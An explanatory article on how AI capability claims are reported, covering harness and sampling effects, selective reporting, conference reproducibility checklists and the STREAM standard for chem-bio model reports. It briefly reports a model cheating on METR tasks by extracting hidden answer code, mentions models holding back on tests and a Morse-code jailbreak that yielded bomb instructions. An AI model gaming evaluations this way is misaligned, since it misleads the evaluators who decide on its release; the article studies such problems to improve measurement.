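# Reporting standards for AI capability claims: pre-registration, ablations, failure logs and replication checklists

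## What an AI capability claim says and why it is hard to check

Developers, academics and government institutes regularly publish claims about what AI systems can do, such as that a model solves some percentage of a set of programming problems or that it could not help an amateur build a weapon. Companies use these claims to sell products, and safety teams use them to decide whether a system is fit for release. A developer usually puts them in a model report (also called a system card), which it publishes with the model to describe its tests and their results. Readers rarely see the work behind those results. Reporting standards are rules about how much of that work testers must write down so that others can judge the result or run the test again. Such rules are new in AI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency inviting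 comments on a draft guide until March 2026, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as only beginning to emerge.

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can or cannot do a specified kind of task at a specified level. The usual evidence is a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, but the score is not the capability itself. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Nobody can observe that directly, so Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a benchmark result is an inference, and that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability already has a theory, usually unstated, of what being capable means.

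### What can move a score

A test measures one model under one set of conditions. The full set of choices behind a score is its configuration. This includes the harness, which is the software around the model during a test (prompts, tools, memory, retries and scoring code). *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of 18,574 papers that evaluate language models, argues that a capability claim that omits these conditions is really a claim about a testing configuration. At least seven choices can change the score: the model version, the prompt, the sampling settings, the tools, the compute budget, the number of attempts and the scoring rule.

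Model names can be misleading because one product family often contains both a large model and a cheaper one. Testing GPT-4o mini, for example, reveals little about GPT-4o. The language and writing style of a prompt can also determine a result, according to *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the AAIMES Network, an international group of government evaluation bodies.

Sampling settings also affect scores, though less obviously. A language model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. Lowering the temperature can change the average score, not just the noise around it. Miller (2024) gives an example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Take a true/false test on which the model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly, from question to question, between one third and one. At normal temperature it scores 67%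 on average. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, so it gets every question right on which its chance was above one half. Those questions make up three quarters of the test, so its score rises to 75%.

Tools and the rest of the harness can change a score by more than that. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects published cases in which only the harness changed. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. That is a gap of 9.5 points, while the six leading models on the leaderboard, all tested in the standard harness, were within 4.9 points of each other. More recently, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model in two different harnesses.

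The compute budget includes how long a model may reason before it answers. The number of attempts allowed affects the reported success rate. A model that solves a task one time in five will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time, so both 20% and 89% can accurately describe the same system.

A capability result also depends on the scoring rule. In June 2026 METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating attempts were counted as failures, 71 hours when they were excluded, and more than 270 hours when they were counted as successes. METR considers none of these figures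 robust.

How much damage this does depends on what the claim is about. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed results from 22 benchmarks for agents (systems that use tools over many steps) and asked how far the rankings would survive a change of conditions. Their measure of reliability is

signal variance ÷ (signal variance + noise variance),

where the signal is the lasting difference between the things in the ranking and the noise is whatever else can reorder them. A value of 1 means a perfectly stable ranking. For fixed pairs of model and harness, they found values between 0.935 and 0.994. For the underlying models the range was 0.148 to 0.841. More tasks would hardly help: even infinitely many similar ones would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097, because the uncertainty comes mostly from how few harnesses anyone has tried.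 So "this system, set up this way, beats that one" is often a well-supported claim, while "this model beats that one" often isn't.

Some of the reported harness effects are probably noise, though. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing only the harness moved one model's score by up to 0.267 on a set of 15 customer-service tasks, a difference of four tasks. In the same study, a complete rerun of one identical configuration scored 0.867, up from 0.733 on the first run, a difference of two tasks.

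Readers could resolve much of this if papers stated their configurations, but most do not. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of the full texts they examined give the evaluation date. Among the texts on models with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% disclose whether it was on. They also estimate that about half of abstracts draw their conclusion about "AI" as a category. They used a language model to code the papers because they lacked the resources for a large enough human panel, so these percentages contain some error.

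### Why "cannot" needs more evidence than "can"

A claim that an AI system can do a task means that it succeeds in at least one configuration, so one well-documented success is enough to support the claim. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) even calls a completed task conclusive and treats it as a lower bound on what the system can do. To claim that a system cannot do a task is to claim that it fails in every configuration anyone is likely to try.

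The success must be genuine, and METR's trouble with cheating shows that a passing score may come from an exploit. Even a genuine success doesn't show how often the system would succeed. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) separates the claim that a capability is completely absent from the claims that it is partially or robustly present. A single success refutes complete absence, but establishing robustness takes many trials over varied inputs.

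A failure is harder to interpret than a success. The system may lack the ability, but the prompt may also have been poor, the budget may have run out, or the model may have refused or held back. To conclude that a system cannot do a task, evaluators have to make these other explanations unlikely. That takes strong elicitation, the effort made to get a model's best performance in a test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that a score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness let the model keep its earlier reasoning and a summary of its history. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure.

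This matters most for safety claims, which state that a system lacks a dangerous capability or will not behave in a harmful way. Most of these claims depend on the system being unable to do something. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a way to find an upper bound on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk. The tester specifies the measure, such as the number of backdoors a model inserts into company code per month, then builds a similar or easier proxy task, elicits the model's best performance on it, and extrapolates to the real setting. If the elicitation was weak, the result is no longer an upper bound.

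Repeated failure is only limited evidence that a model cannot do a task. If a model fails all of 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3% per attempt, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, someone who tried 1,000 times would expect around 30 successes. This bound applies only to the configuration tested.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes using the effort a motivated bad actor would put in as the yardstick for how much elicitation is enough. It concedes that there will always be some further way to improve a model's performance, and leaves the right amount of elicitation as an open question. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judges that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. Its example is a system that consistently gave bomb-making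 instructions to people who asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system was released.

Evaluators still have to reach conclusions, and they often use evidence from outside the test to do so. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. Its own measurement was too unstable to support this judgment, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. This reasoning may well be sound, but a reader who wants to check the conclusion needs to know about the other evidence.

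### How selection inflates a score

Suppose a model's true accuracy on some kind of question is 60%, and a test contains 400 such questions. Miller gives the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, as

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/400) ≈ 0.0245,

or about 2.4 percentage points. A single honest run will land between roughly 55% and 65% nineteen times out of twenty.

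Now suppose someone runs the test 20 times, with fresh questions each time, and publishes only the highest score. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the expected published score is about 64.6%, even though the model has not improved. A reader who computes the usual 95% interval around 64.6% gets roughly 60% to 69%, and the model's true accuracy is at the bottom edge of that range.

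In practice, testers tend to rerun the same 400 questions, which makes the tries correlated and shrinks the effect. Miller splits a score's variance into a part from the choice of questions and a part from randomness in the model's answers. Only the second part applies to reruns on the same questions, so a model that gives identical answers every time would gain nothing from them. In his worked example, with difficulty spread evenly across the questions, randomness in the answers accounts for two thirds of the variance. If the same proportion held for the 60% model, reruns would scatter by about 2.0 points instead of 2.4, and the best of 20 would average about 63.7%.

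But people usually change something between runs rather than repeat an identical test twenty times. They try another prompt, a different temperature or a new harness, or they drop a few questions that look faulty. Methodologists call these choices researcher degrees of freedom. Each is defensible, but someone can vary them until the wanted result appears. Some of the changes do improve the system, and picking the best one is then ordinary engineering. The winning version's score still includes the luck that helped it win, and the way to remove that luck is to run the version again on fresh questions.

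Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some developers could test many private variants there and publish only the best. It counts 27 such variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4. To measure the effect of a second try alone, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. That gap is well within the margins of error, so a developer who can choose the higher score gains places from noise. How much Meta gained is unknown because the private scores were never published. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

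### Honest error, undisclosed selection and fabrication

Misleading claims have different causes, and reporting rules work better against some than others. Honest errors are the easiest to address. For example, Miller found that the confidence intervals in the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models were probably too narrow on some tests, because the calculation treated questions as independent when many were about the same passage of text. He could see this only because the report included confidence intervals, which most reports did not.

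Undisclosed selection means that the published numbers are real but the reader doesn't know what the authors left out. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the field's common reporting faults: researchers report the best of many test runs instead of averages and variances. They may do so in good faith, sincerely regarding the earlier runs as debugging. General requests for transparency do little to prevent this. It is more effective to require authors to state how many runs they did and how they chose the one they report, because an author who wants to hide the selection then has to state something false.

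Fabrication means inventing or altering results. Someone who makes up a score can also make up the number of runs and fill in every item on a form. Disclosure rules can make fabrication more laborious and give others more details to check for inconsistencies, but someone has to rerun the work or inspect the original records to detect it.

### Reproduction, replication and the other checks

Reproduction means getting the reported result again with the original code and data. Replication means reaching the same conclusion with independently written code or new data. A reproduction can succeed even when the result is wrong, because a bug in the original code will produce the same wrong number again. Replication is the harder test, and when it fails, the cause may be hard to find.

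Authors define "reproducibility" and "replication" in different ways, so it helps to check which meaning a paper intends. Under one definition that Semmelrock and colleagues adopt, a study is reproducible if independent investigators can draw the same conclusions by following the original documentation. This covers much of what others call replication. They also distinguish whether the second team obtains the same outcome, or only the same analysis or interpretation. AAIMES Network asks for enough detail to let others "replicate the evaluation", which could mean simply running it again.

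The table matches each of the main practices to the error it is meant to catch.

| Practice | What people do | Error it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting checklist | Authors state, usually at submission, which items on a list they have reported | Omitted settings, sample sizes or error bars |
| Evaluation report | Testers describe the configuration, the elicitation and the uncertainty | A score read as a fact about the model alone; a "cannot" that rests on weak elicitation |
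| Pre-registration | Researchers deposit a time-stamped plan of hypotheses, methods and decision rules before the results exist | Choosing the analysis after seeing the result |
| Ablation | Researchers remove or replace one part of a system and measure the change | Crediting the wrong part for a result |
| Failure log (or failure ledger) | The team records every run as the work happens, including crashed, discarded and negative ones | The best of many tries passed off as the only one |
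| Replication | Another team writes its own code or gathers new data | Results that depend on a bug, a lucky sample or one team's setup |
| Outside check | Independent testers get access to a closed model or to the developer's records | Errors, selection or fabrication that ordinary readers have no means to detect |

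## How conferences came to require reporting checklists

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, where volunteer reviewers help decide which papers are accepted. The organisers of a few large conferences can therefore change what researchers across the field report. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the five leading AI conferences introduced a reporting checklist between 2019 and 2023.

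Medicine adopted reporting checklists before AI did. In 1996 a group of medical researchers published CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which lists what a report of a randomised trial should contain. Authors must state which outcomes they planned to measure, how they randomly assigned patients to treatments, how they hid the next assignment from the staff enrolling patients, and where the trial took place. *Challenges in identifying and quantifying country-level participation in multi-country randomised controlled trials* (Larkin, Alanza and colleagues, 2024) explains why the location matters with the example of a clinician who needs to know the setting to judge whether a result applies to her own patients. Hundreds of journals now require CONSORT. Other branches of health research wrote their own checklists, and the EQUATOR Network, a public register, now holds more than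 400.

Machine learning followed a similar route about twenty years later. Researchers complained in print that papers left out necessary information, a few of them drafted a checklist, one large conference made it part of submission, and other conferences copied it.

### The complaints

One complaint came from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues tested two well-known algorithms in the same simulated environment and found that different programmers' implementations of the same algorithm gave different results. Naming the algorithm is therefore not enough for readers to reproduce a paper's result. Joelle Pineau, one of Henderson's co-authors, went on to help run the NeurIPS reforms. In *Machine Learning Reproducibility* (2019), a talk on those reforms, Pineau and Sinha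 used these comparisons to explain why the reforms were needed.

Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018) asked how common such gaps were. They randomly selected 400 AI conference papers from 2013 to 2016 and checked each by hand for the information another team would need to repeat the work. They didn't rerun any experiments, which would have taken far longer, so they could check a larger sample and had no reason to favour papers that looked easy to repeat. Their standard for usable code was demanding. Semmelrock and colleagues summarise it as requiring authors to publish the hypothesis, the prediction method, the source code, the hardware, the software dependencies, the experimental setup and the code that ran the experiment. A survey of this kind measures only how well results are documented, which doesn't determine whether they are correct.

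Pineau made a smaller count of 50 reinforcement learning papers published in 2018 at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three main machine learning conferences. Of these, 90% gave all the hyperparameters (settings that researchers choose before training, such as how fast the model learns) for the method they proposed, but only 60% gave them for the older methods they compared it with. About 55% linked to code, 20% explained how the hyperparameters were chosen, 10% tested on some form of held-out data, and 5% used a significance test. These figures must be rounded, since 5% of 50 is two and a half papers.

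A new method can beat an old one simply because researchers tuned the new one carefully and left the old one at its default settings. Readers can't rule this out in the 40% of papers that do not fully describe the older methods' settings. When researchers don't explain how they chose their own method's settings, readers also can't tell how many they tried before one worked.

### The NeurIPS 2019 programme

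NeurIPS responded with a three-part programme, described in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020). The first part was a code policy. NeurIPS expected researchers to release code for accepted papers that presented a new algorithm and experiments, but did not enforce this. The code was not due until the final version of the paper, so reviewers might never see it. Researchers could submit a new implementation instead of the code that produced the published numbers. They could also leave out parts that depended on private data, unusual hardware or commercial software, with an explanation.

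The exemptions answered objections the organisers had heard. Some authors worked with confidential health or financial data, and the organisers suggested that they add results on a public dataset. Companies worried about intellectual property. Other critics pointed out that few people could afford to rerun the largest experiments, or that anyone who reuses the original code also reuses its mistakes. The organisers agreed with that last point but thought that code still made a result much easier to check. Earlier that year, ICML had tried a different inducement, telling authors in a set of answers on its 2019 code policy that code would count as additional evidence for their results and could help if something in the paper was unclear, but that good papers could get in without it.

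The second part was a reproducibility challenge. Volunteers, many of them students on a graduate course, each chose an accepted paper and tried to reproduce its results. They could write to the authors through a public website, where they also posted their reports. ICLR had hosted the first such challenge in 2018.

The checklist was the third part. Its drafters borrowed heavily from one that the journal *Nature* used for the life sciences. They proposed it at NeurIPS in late 2018, tested it on the final versions of that year's papers, and used the authors' feedback to cut some repetitive questions. The table lists all 17 items of the version that became compulsory in 2019, with the problem each one guards against.

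| Part of the paper | What authors say they have included | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Models and algorithms | A clear description of the mathematical setting, algorithm or model | Another team builds something different under the same name |
| | An analysis of complexity (time, memory, sample size) | Readers can't tell what the method would cost at a larger scale |
| | A link to the source code, with everything it depends on | Details that the text omits stay hidden |
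| Theoretical claims | A statement of the result | It is unclear what the authors have proved |
| | An explanation of the assumptions | Others apply the result where it doesn't hold |
| | A complete proof | Nobody can check the reasoning |
| Figures and tables | How the authors collected the data, with sample size | Readers can't judge how noisy the numbers are |
| | A link to the dataset or simulation | Nobody else can run the same test |
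| | Any data excluded, and any pre-processing | Authors can drop inconvenient cases unnoticed |
| | How they divided the data into training, validation and test sets | The model may have trained on the test |
| | The range of hyperparameters considered, how they picked the best, and the final values | Heavy tuning looks like a better method |
| | The exact number of evaluation runs | The best of many runs looks like the only one |
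| | How they ran the experiments | Other teams have to guess the procedure |
| | A definition of the measure or statistic | Papers report different quantities under one name |
| | Clearly defined error bars | A difference may be noise |
| | An average and a measure of variation | A lucky run passes for a typical one |
| | The computing infrastructure | Effects of the hardware go unnoticed |

Authors had to fill in the form twice, in May 2019 when they submitted the paper and in October when they handed in the final version. For each item they chose "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and could add a comment. Reviewers could see the answers, and the review form included a question about whether they had been useful. Pineau and colleagues mention no penalty for answering "no".

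Several checklist items directly address the selection effects described earlier, such as publishing the best of many runs. But an author can answer just "yes", so readers learn the number of runs only if the author reports it in the paper and they look for it there.

### How other conferences copied it

By 2019, Dodge and colleagues had drawn up a separate checklist for natural language processing. According to *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), the EMNLP conference adopted it in 2020, and two more of the field's main conferences, NAACL and ACL, used it in 2021. It overlaps with the NeurIPS list but covers the search for good settings in more detail. NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* includes the number of training and evaluation runs, the bounds tried for each hyperparameter, and the running time or energy use. Authors must also give the validation score for every test score. Researchers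 are supposed to use validation data to choose between versions of a model and use the test data only at the end, so readers have reason to ask how a version was chosen if it does well on the test but poorly in validation.

AAAI and IJCAI, which both cover all of AI, followed in 2021. In 2022 ICLR began inviting authors to add an optional reproducibility statement, but it never adopted such a checklist. Coakley and colleagues date ICML's checklist to 2023, although Pineau and colleagues write that ICML had already adapted the NeurIPS one for its 2020 conference. The later date fits the paper guidelines in ICML (2023), which ICML based on a broader checklist that NeurIPS had introduced in 2021. ICML asked authors to check their papers against these guidelines and told reviewers to consider them too.

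The checklists introduced on these dates imposed very different obligations. In 2021 ACL required the form with every full paper, but its *Reproducibility FAQs* told authors that they didn't have to address the items in the paper itself, so a "yes" could refer to information that readers would never find. The 2023 edition of AAAI's *Reproducibility Checklist* allowed a "yes" only if the information was in the paper or in an appendix to which the paper explicitly referred. It also offered "partial" as an answer to some questions. IJCAI and the main computer vision conferences published a checklist but did not collect the answers. MIDL, a smaller conference on medical imaging, assured authors in its *Reproducibility guidelines* that ignoring them would not affect the reviews. Comparing papers from before and after "the checklist" at several conferences therefore mixes these different policies.

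### The rules in 2026

The NeurIPS checklist now has 16 questions. The first eight cover the evidence: limitations, proofs, access to code and data, experimental details, statistical significance, computing resources, whether the main claims match the results, and whether others could reproduce the main results. The rest are mostly about ethics, including social impact, licences and the treatment of human participants. In the last, authors declare any important use of language models in the research method.

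In its paper template, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors to answer each checklist question with "yes", "no" or "N/A" and to justify the answer in a sentence or two. If the answer is "yes", they should also say which section contains the information. Reviewers, the area chairs who oversee them and the ethics reviewers see the answers, and NeurIPS publishes the final checklist with the paper. The organisers reject a paper without review if the checklist is missing.

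Answering "no" to a checklist question generally isn't grounds for rejection if the author gives a good reason, for example that error bars would have taken too much computation. NeurIPS is strictest about whether the claims match the results and whether others could reproduce them, and it warns authors that reviewers will look unfavorably on a "no" to either question. But reviewers can't reject a paper just for missing code unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. For closed models, NeurIPS accepts that access may be limited but still wants other researchers to have some way to reproduce or verify the results.

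The "N/A" answer is a weak point in the NeurIPS checklist because it can mean either that a question doesn't apply or that the information isn't available. A researcher can answer "N/A" to the question about error bars because the paper is theoretical, or because they ran experiments but failed to record error bars that readers need. Readers can distinguish these cases only from the written justification.

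Some of the 2019 questions have become more precise. Authors who report error bars should now say what variation the bars capture, how they calculated them and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. But authors are no longer asked for the exact number of evaluation runs. The nearest substitute, in the guidance on computing resources, is to disclose whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, for instance on failed runs left out of the paper. This can alert readers to unreported work, but it doesn't show how many attempts were made to get a particular score.

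NeurIPS also gives authors and reviewers different accounts of how reviewers should use the checklist. In the template, it says that reviewers will be asked to use the checklist as one factor in their evaluation. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) only tells reviewers to "feel free" to use it as a tool. In its general guidelines for reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) treats reproducibility as a matter of clear writing, describing a superbly written paper as one from which an expert could reproduce the results.

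Natural language processing conferences now ask for more than ACL did in 2021. ACL Rolling Review, their shared review system, requires authors who answer "yes" to a checklist question to name the relevant section, and those who answer "no" to give a reason or the missing information. Papers that systematically fail to do this are rejected. Its reviewers, too, treat the answers as one factor among several.

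### Why the rules took this form

Adding a checklist takes a conference little effort, because the organisers only add a form to the submission system and authors fill it in. Checking the answers would take much more work. NeurIPS received 6,743 submissions in 2019, and the number of papers published each year at the five leading conferences grew from 1,206 in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024. No volunteer committee could rerun experiments on that scale, and reviewers are already short of the time they would need even to check every "yes" against the paper. Semmelrock and colleagues name this extra workload as one drawback of conference checklists and mention a proposal to have language models help with the reviewing.

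Authors fill in the checklists themselves, and they have a strong interest in getting the paper accepted. Semmelrock and colleagues describe a culture that rewards frequent publication in prestigious venues and treats open research as unpaid extra work. An author short of time can tick "yes" in seconds, while tidying up code for others to use may take days. The 2026 NeurIPS rules don't entirely remove this temptation, because authors can put their supporting evidence in the supplementary material, which reviewers don't have to read, so a "yes" can refer to evidence that no reviewer has seen.

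Conferences also compete for papers. If one required full code and data and its rivals did not, some authors would probably submit elsewhere, particularly those at companies that can't release either. Coakley and colleagues note that authors may choose a conference partly by its requirements. The NeurIPS organisers evidently had this in mind when they reported, with some relief, that submissions had risen by nearly 40% in 2019 and inferred that the new rules had not deterred authors. The rise is weak evidence for that because the field was growing so fast, and the 2019 rules were easy to follow anyway.

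The same competition for papers makes a mild rule easy to copy. Authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference on the calendar, and filling in a second, similar checklist adds little work. A conference can therefore adopt one to show that it takes reproducibility seriously, with little risk of losing papers. A requirement to have someone else run the code would be harder to spread, because the first conference to impose it would face the greatest risk of losing papers.

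### The charge of formality

Critics object that authors will treat any such form as a formality, and some of the answers from 2019 support them. Authors claimed to have clearly described their method in 97% of the papers submitted to NeurIPS that year, so that answer was of little help to reviewers. Pineau and colleagues were surprised that authors said they had clearly defined their measures or statistics in 87% of submissions, yet marked error bars as "not applicable" in 36%. Some of those papers were purely theoretical, but only about 9% of submissions gave theory as their main subject, so many of the others presumably reported results without error bars.

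Defenders reply that a checklist is only meant to set a minimum. Pineau and colleagues compare it to the pre-flight checklists that Boeing introduced in 1935 after a prototype crashed, and to those that surgical teams use to prevent oversights. Skilled people forget routine steps, and a list reminds them. On this view, the checklist works if an author reads the question about excluded data, realises that the paper doesn't mention any, and adds a sentence, even if no reviewer looks at the answer.

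A checklist guards well against forgetfulness, but the comparison with aviation is limited. A pilot runs through the list before take-off, when there is still time to fix a fault, and has every reason to want to find one. An author usually fills in the form at submission, after the experiments are over, and may prefer not to find anything. It is easy then to add a missing definition or a link to the code, but it may be too late to report how many times the experiment ran if nobody kept count.

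## What developers and evaluators should report about a model evaluation

Conference checklists are written for papers that pass through reviewers and experiments that another team could, at least in principle, repeat. Most model reports meet neither condition. The developer decides what goes into the report, and no programme committee can send it back. Outsiders usually can't rerun the tests, because the developer keeps the model's weights private and may have tested a version it never released, such as one without safeguards. The test questions may also be secret, because they contain information that would help someone build a weapon or because the developer fears that future models will learn the answers if the questions appear online.

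The results also inform a decision about release and safeguards, so readers need to know which result would have changed that decision, how long the safety team had to consider the results, and whether anyone on the team disagreed with the conclusion. No NeurIPS checklist question covers this information.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for these conditions. STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) has 28 criteria in six groups. Its first version covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, although many of the criteria would suit other tests of dangerous capabilities. The drafters took comments from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum requirement and one point for meeting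 the fuller one. Only information in the model report counts, so a developer gets no credit for human scores published by a benchmark's designers unless it repeats them in the report.

### What STREAM requires

The three criteria on threat relevance connect the test to a particular danger. The developer must state who might misuse the model, what they might do and which of the model's capabilities would help them. McCaslin and colleagues provide sample text about a small group with about $15,000 and no science training beyond an undergraduate degree who want to make a dangerous pathogen. Laboratory technique is a major obstacle for such a group, so the developer tests whether the model can troubleshoot laboratory experiments. The developer should also include a sample question and answer in the report and say whether the question is typical of the test.

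Developers must also state which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability, and whether they chose these thresholds before running the test. In one example, undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test that is easier than real laboratory work. A model that scores lower probably lacks the capability, but one that scores higher may or may not have it, so the developer has to test further. A low score on an easy test can be stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability than a low score on a hard test, provided the elicitation was strong.

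Nine criteria cover how the developer built and scored the test. The report should give the number of questions and, if the developer used only some of them, how it chose them. It should describe the answer format and the scoring, and explain any departure from the method the test's designers recommend. It should also say who wrote the answer key and who checked it. If people graded the answers, the report should give their qualifications, their instructions and how often they agreed. If a model did the grading, the report should name it, describe its instructions and say whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts. This comparison matters because models tend to give higher marks to answers from their own model family.

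Under the three criteria on elicitation, the developer first states the exact version tested and whether it is the one released. The developer then lists the safeguards that were active and any attempts to get around them. A complete account also covers the prompts, the tools, the rest of the harness, the sampling settings and the limits on time or output. It is best to test the model both with and without safeguards. The version without them does not always score higher, because training a model not to refuse can damage its other abilities. McCaslin and colleagues point to an OpenAI report in which the version with safeguards did better on two of these tests.

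Developers should usually report both the average score and the highest. The average describes typical behaviour, while the highest matters because a single dangerous answer could cause harm. They should also report a confidence interval, the number of runs, and ablations or other changes in the test conditions. An unstated condition can make a large difference to the score. In the sample text, a fictional model averages 47.3% in the standard setup, 52.6% with a better harness, and 63.7% when it can also work for longer and submit the best of five answers.

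A score also needs a comparison, preferably with the performance of human experts. The most important facts to report about a human baseline are how many people took part, how the developer recruited them, what they scored, how long they had and what motivated them. Bored or hurried experts will score badly and make the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why and offer another comparison, such as an older model. But if each new model only has to look acceptable beside the last one, small increases can add up to a dangerous capability without anyone raising the alarm.

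The last five criteria concern what the developer concluded from the tests. The developer should state its conclusion about the risk and how much each test contributed. It should also say what evidence would have changed that conclusion, and whether it recorded this in advance, either publicly or with a credible outsider. It should forecast how much better the model might perform in three to six months as people find better prompts and tools, or in one to two years if it releases the weights. Finally, it should report how much time the safety team had before release, which has sometimes been only hours or days, and describe any serious disagreements.

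A high STREAM score shows that outsiders have enough information to judge an evaluation, but it doesn't show that the evaluation was good or that the model is safe. A developer could get full marks for a badly designed test by describing it completely. It can also get full credit on some criteria by explaining why it skipped a step, such as running ablations or checking its automated grader against human experts. This is reasonable in a reporting standard, since a reader who knows that nobody checked the grader can discount the result. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score as a safety rating.

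### How three model reports compared

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published all three reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed. For most of the benchmarks, two analysts independently scored the reporting and wrote down their reasons, and then all three researchers met to settle disagreements, but only one analyst did the first round for Gemini. The researchers also sent their scores to the companies and considered any objections.

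For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one of the three reports met the minimum, and for eight, at least one report fully satisfied the criterion. No report met the minimum for the remaining seven of the 23. The reports met fewer criteria on individual benchmarks. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one biology benchmark, but only 8 of 22 for another. The Claude report at least partly met no more than 11 of 23 for any benchmark, and the Gemini report no more than 5 of 19.

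Developers could easily fill many of the gaps, because one had already published what another left out. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory procedures. Google reported labelled confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported human scores without labelled confidence intervals.

The Gemini report was hard to interpret because it lacked human scores. It showed that the new model did somewhat better than earlier Gemini models, which is little evidence of how dangerous it is. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores for the same six tests and found that the model beat the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. This comparison is too favourable to the model on the virology test, as they acknowledge, because the experts took a harder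 version.

None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have changed the developer's conclusion. A missing sample question matters most when the test is private. Anthropic described one benchmark as 33 questions on biological weapons and specific steps in making them. Readers can't tell from this description whether the model had to recall facts or work out a plan.

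Reed and colleagues chose some of the most detailed reports available, so these results probably overstate how well the industry was reporting in early 2025. They have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time, which would make the figures too low for today's reports. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they accept that others could reasonably score some items differently.

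### Rewriting one claim

The o3 report shows how the choice of question format can mislead readers. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on the virology test, the same as its older model o1, using a format in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later published a recommendation to use a harder format in which the model has to identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models this way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The two models may have tied at 59% because both were near the ceiling of the easier version. OpenAI stated which format it had used, but few readers would have guessed that the choice could hide a nine-point improvement.

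Suppose a developer writes, "Model B scores 59% on virology troubleshooting, the same as Model A." A version that follows STREAM might read as below. The two models' average scores are those SecureBio measured for o3 and o1, and all other details are invented.

> We use this test to judge whether Model B could give an untrained person the troubleshooting advice of a professional virologist. Lack of such advice is only one of the obstacles to making a virus. Outside virologists wrote the 300 questions, and a second group checked the answers. We used all 300 in the format the designers recommend, which requires the model to identify every correct statement. We tested the released version and a copy that we had trained not to refuse. The copy scored higher, so we report its results. It could search the web and write up to 30,000 tokens (word fragments) per question. The appendix gives the prompts,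 other settings, and a typical question and answer. Over ten runs the copy averaged 44% (95% confidence interval 39% to 49%), and its best run reached 47%. Without web search it averaged 40%. Model A averaged 35% (30% to 40%) under the same conditions as Model B's main test. Twelve virologists with doctorates averaged 30% (25% to 35%). We recruited them through a professional society, gave them web access and 20 minutes per question, and paid a bonus for high scores. Before testing, we told a government AI institute that we would treat a score below 25% as strong evidence that the model lacked this capability. Model B scored well above that, so we could not rule the capability out. We therefore released the model with our stricter biological safeguards. We expect better prompts and tools to add about five points within six months, which would not change this decision. Our safety team had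 twelve days to consider the results, and one of its six members wanted to delay the release.

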